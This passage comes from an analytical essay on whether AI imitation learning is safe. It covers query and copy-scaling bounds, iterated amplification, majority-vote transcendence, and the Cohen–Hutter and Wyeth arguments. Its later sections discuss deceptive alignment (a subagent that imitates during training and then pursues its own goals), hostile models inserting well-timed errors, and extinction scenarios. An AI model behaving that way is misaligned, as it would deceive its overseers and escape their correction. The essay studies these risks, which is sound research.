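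Queries limit the gain in speed. Suppose the demonstrator takes a minute per choice, and the imitator is 100 times as fast but hands her 1% of the choices. A hundred choices then take about two minutes, one for the imitator's 99 and one for hers, so the work goes about 50 times as fast as if she did it alone. If she has to make 10% of the choices, it goes only about nine times as fast.

The risk of disaster grows with the number of copies of an imitator. Suppose the demonstrator causes a certain disaster with probability one in a billion per year, and each imitator's guarantee allows twice her risk plus an additional one in a million. The table shows the chance that at least one copy causes the disaster within a year, if copies go wrong independently.

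| Number working | If all are demonstrators | Most the guarantee allows for imitators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |

Nearly all the risk in the last column comes from the slip. However, copies of one trained network would probably not fail independently. If they all share the same flaw, the chance that any of them fails stays near one in a million, but when one fails, they all do. Compared with independent failures, this makes a disaster that a single copy can cause less likely and one that needs many copies much more likely.

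The theorems about the pessimistic imitator allow a better arrangement, in which all the copies share one set of posterior weights and take turns within a single history. A thousand copies then count as one imitator taking a thousand times as many steps. The slip, α/w(true), does not grow, because it already covers all the imitator's steps. The bound on queries grows with the two-thirds power of the number of steps, so it is 100 times the bound for one copy, rather than 1,000 times. But the bound on rare events gets worse. In the earlier example with 100 steps, it could exclude an event B only if D(B) was below 10^(−7,400). With 1,000 copies taking 100 steps each, D(B) must be below about 10^(−740,000).

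Even a guarantee without a slip weakens quickly for events that need a contribution from every copy. If each copy can multiply the probability of its own part by 1 + ε, then N copies can multiply the probability of the whole by (1 + ε)^N. With 1,000 copies, ε must be about 0.1% to keep this factor near 2.7. Christiano made this point in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, about a large tree of imitated people who answer one another's questions. He said ε may have to shrink to about 1/N, and the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. Cohen, who had not proved a bound of this form, doubted that a larger ε would be enough. Christiano wondered whether the imitator could avoid the problem by learning from what the demonstrator would have done elsewhere in the tree, but he had not worked this out.

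All these bounds compare N imitators with N demonstrators, but nobody has observed what a thousand copies of the travel agent would do. Together they might book every hotel room in a town, even if none of them did anything unusual.

### Imitating a person who has help

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a system on problems too hard for a person to solve or judge directly. The method builds up a training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems, and it uses no external reward function. They tested it on algorithmic tasks.

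The version closest to plain imitation is imitative amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines it using an operator, Amp. If M is a model, Amp(M) is the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to M. Training repeatedly teaches M to imitate Amp(M).

For example, suppose a person spends ten minutes on each question.

1. The first imitator learns to answer as she does by herself.
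2. She then answers harder questions, and may put three smaller questions to the first imitator each time. A second imitator learns to answer as she does with this help.
3. She gets the second imitator as her helper, a third imitator learns from the result, and so on.

After ten rounds of help, a single answer represents the work of a tree of 88,573 people, or about seven years of full-time work. Because the demonstrator improves from round to round, no step requires a result that its demonstrator rarely achieves.

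Shimi doubted that the safety result would still hold here. Even if each round limits how far the imitator drifts from its demonstrator, the next demonstrator relies on that imitator, so the drift could grow with every round.

Kosoy did not think this was fatal. The theorems cover imitation over a long period, and amplification effectively lengthens that period. Choosing α more cautiously can compensate, with a bounded penalty. Cohen thought that the bounds for successive rounds should chain together, but agreed that they would definitely grow.

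How fast the errors grow depends on what is being bounded. Suppose each imitator can make any answer at most 1.01 times as likely as its own demonstrator does. If the person asks one question per round, the factors multiply to about 1.12 after ten rounds. With three questions per round, errors enter at every point in the tree, and the product is about 10³⁸³. To bring the product down to about 2.7, ε (0.01 in this example) would have to be 1/88,573, which is Christiano's 1/N.

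The slip is more manageable, and Kosoy's reply seems right on this point. A pessimistic imitator has one slip covering its whole lifetime, however many questions it answers. If each answer instead carried its own independent slip of one in a million, the total over the tree could reach about 9%. Ten rounds of help involve 11 imitators, so if w(true) is the same for each, their total slip is at most 11 times α/w(true). Dividing α by 11 restores the original slip but makes the constant Q about 1,300 times as large.

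Kosoy also noted that after enough rounds, the person and her helpers form a system too complex to simulate exactly, so the true model is no longer on the list. She hoped that infra-Bayesianism would solve this. She also worried that an imitator that predicts people in unusual circumstances might predict a hostile AI interfering with them, in the future or in some hypothetical scenario. She thought that amplifying by running people in parallel, as in the tree, would avoid this, but only for problems that can be divided up.

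Finally, a bound relative to the tree is useful only if the tree is safe. Christiano said that the idealised tree is probably not aligned with human interests, even if the imitation is faithful. Another participant's simpler objection was that humans have bad safety properties.

### Removing mistakes by majority

An imitator can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from without any help. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show that this requires more than copying. If several experts label the same kinds of situations and the imitator learns the average of their choices perfectly, its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

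An imitator can do better than its demonstrators by always taking the action they are most likely to take. If each chess player in a group finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise chooses among six inferior moves, with probability 10% each, an imitator that samples from this distribution also finds the best move 40% of the time. An imitator that always takes the most common move, as if the players had voted, finds the best move every time. Lowering a model's sampling temperature has nearly this effect, because it concentrates probability on the most likely actions.

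Zhang and colleagues trained three small transformer models to predict moves in games from the chess website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. The third did not surpass its players. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the first model, a chess engine's estimate of the chance of winning after a move rose by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

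They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random blunders, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes them. Measurements of common positions support this, since moves varied less in the data with the higher rating limits. They also say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

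This explains how the method can beat every demonstrator without taking any action that none of them would take. The right move is common at every turn, but the players don't make it consistently. Taking the most common action also has the opposite effect from conditioning on a rare outcome. A stray model with one millionth of the weight has almost no chance of determining the most common action, whereas conditioning can give it most of the weight.

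But the method has no bounded-factor guarantee over a whole history. For example, the travel agent's client should get vegetarian options with probability 2/3. An imitator that always picks the more common answer says yes every time, treating the agent's variation as error when it was part of the service. Each yes is 1.5 times as probable under a probability of 1 as under 2/3, so after 12 requests the whole record is about 130 times as probable, and the client leaves.

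A long run of good actions can also lead the imitator to infer the wrong demonstrator. Suppose one player in a million secretly uses a chess engine that always finds the best move. Each best move in the record makes that player 2.5 times as likely relative to the others, so after 16 of them, an imitator that infers the player from the record assigns the cheat a probability above one half. The cheat's choices then outweigh everyone else's combined in the imitator's predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that their model's internal representations reflect the identity of the players, so this kind of inference is plausible.

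The vote also fails when people share a mistake. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who each knew some invented facts about fictional people and places and believed falsehoods about the rest, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' wrong answers differed. If all the experts who were wrong about a fact had believed the same falsehood, the vote would have pushed accuracy from 20% to zero.

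Abreu and colleagues describe two further ways a model can surpass its sources. In *skill selection*, the model answers each question as people who know the subject would. This works if they write more about it than others do, as when lawyers write most of the text about law. In *skill generalization*, the model combines facts that no single expert has. If one expert knows the town where a person was born and another knows which country the town is in, the model can name the country of birth.

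A bound on imitation can allow skill selection, because each answer is one that some expert would give, even though no expert would give all of them. Skill generalization may produce an answer that no demonstrator would ever give. Requiring strict closeness to the demonstrators then rules out the improvement along with the disasters.

### The case that plain imitation is safe enough

Even an imitator that is no better than people could matter if it were reliably safe. Cohen and Hutter, whose paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, argue that advanced imitators probably would not cause human extinction. They write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would then accept extinction, so a program that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome must carefully justify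 every step.

The argument is strong against the idea that a good imitator would typically cause extinction. It is weaker against rare failures, which ordinary training hardly penalises and which would no longer be rare with a million copies running.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that imitators are dangerous. In most of them, the danger is that part of the program takes over the whole to pursue its own goals.

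One of them is Christiano's version of the argument about hostile models, in which intelligent beings broadcast data from a random world where predictions are important and exploitable, happen to choose ours, and later insert a few well-timed errors. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler model would leave out the beings and draw directly from the same distribution over important and exploitable worlds. It would fit the data just as well and contain no one with a reason to insert errors. Including the beings also saves no bits on specifying where in the world the data come from, since the beings have to find the same place.

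Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives. Christiano had rejected similar reasoning in 2021. He said that the simplest program that predicts well on a real computer may reason about which parts of reality are important, but that this does not mean reality works that way. The dispute therefore depends on whether the distribution has a shorter description than a simple universe whose inhabitants work out the distribution, and neither side has calculated these lengths.

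Another rebuttal concerns deceptive alignment, an idea from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. In this scenario, a neural network contains a goal-directed part, which Cohen and Hutter call a subagent. The subagent imitates well during training so that training does not change it, then pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter have two main objections.

- The subagent would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that later outputs will affect the world. Training selects it only for its contribution to one prediction at a time, so it has no need for any of these beliefs.
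- Another part of the network must already compute what a human would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output, which a constant "yes" would do just as well. Each update should therefore tend to wear the subagent away or put its parameters to better use.

They don't consider the second objection conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. For example, the argument becomes more complicated if the two parts share parameters. The argument also seems to have a gap, because if the subagent's approval is so firm that small changes to its parameters never affect the output, training on prediction error won't change those parameters. Something else, such as a penalty on large parameters, would have to remove the subagent.

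### Is faithful imitation as hard as alignment?

Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, shares Cohen and Hutter's hope for imitation but is less confident in current methods. His 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* replies to them directly. He suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default, and he cites later, more pessimistic work by Cohen and others on staying close to a learned imitator.

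One of Wyeth's reasons is an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that predicting a person can be harder than being one. A simulation of the demonstrator's brain produces one answer at a time, but training scores an imitator on the probability it gave to whatever she did. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million answer by simulation would take about a million runs, so training may favour something cleverer than a simulation of her. Wyeth accepts the argument, though he thinks it is unclear whether the result would have long-term goals of its own. Even without such goals, it might behave unlike her in new situations.

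He suggests making the prediction easier. If a person's next action is nearly certain given the available data, simulating her and predicting her take about the same effort. He would therefore give the imitator recordings from her brain, and gradually increase their delay during training so that it cannot just read off a choice she has already made. He would also train it from scratch instead of starting from a large language model, so that if it failed to imitate her, it would probably not be much more intelligent than she is. In a later note, he says the biggest obstacle is that the data must contain everything about the outside world that affects her actions, because otherwise the imitator has to predict the world too.

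Wyeth regards faithful imitation as roughly equivalent to alignment. An AI aligned with someone has to represent her in enough detail to understand her values, and it has to care about them. A faithful imitator does both, because it pursues her values as she does. He suspects that any other solution would have to build such a model of her anyway. He therefore doesn't see imitation as an easy way around the alignment problem, but he prefers it because the remaining work seems to him more like ordinary engineering and theory than philosophy.

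Critics doubt that a copy would stay faithful for long. One said that his own values had changed in ten years, so a copy of him running much faster would soon diverge. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes. Any bound on imitation over long periods raises the same question, because a copy with a thousand years of experience has no demonstrator to be compared with.

Wyeth also acknowledges Shimi's objection. A working copy could run faster as computers improve, which might make a modest and safe superintelligence possible. But he expects this to scale worse, by more than a constant factor, than training a huge model and then applying reinforcement learning. A commenter asked who would win if one company used only human copies and another built minds with far larger working memories and no human limits. Wyeth suggested that regulation could stop the second company, or that the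 copies could learn to improve themselves with little loss of alignment. Cohen and Hutter also look to regulation, and want governments to restrict long-term planning agents without restricting imitators as heavily. If developers can reach human-level AI only through reinforcement learning, however, such a policy would in effect stop them from building it.
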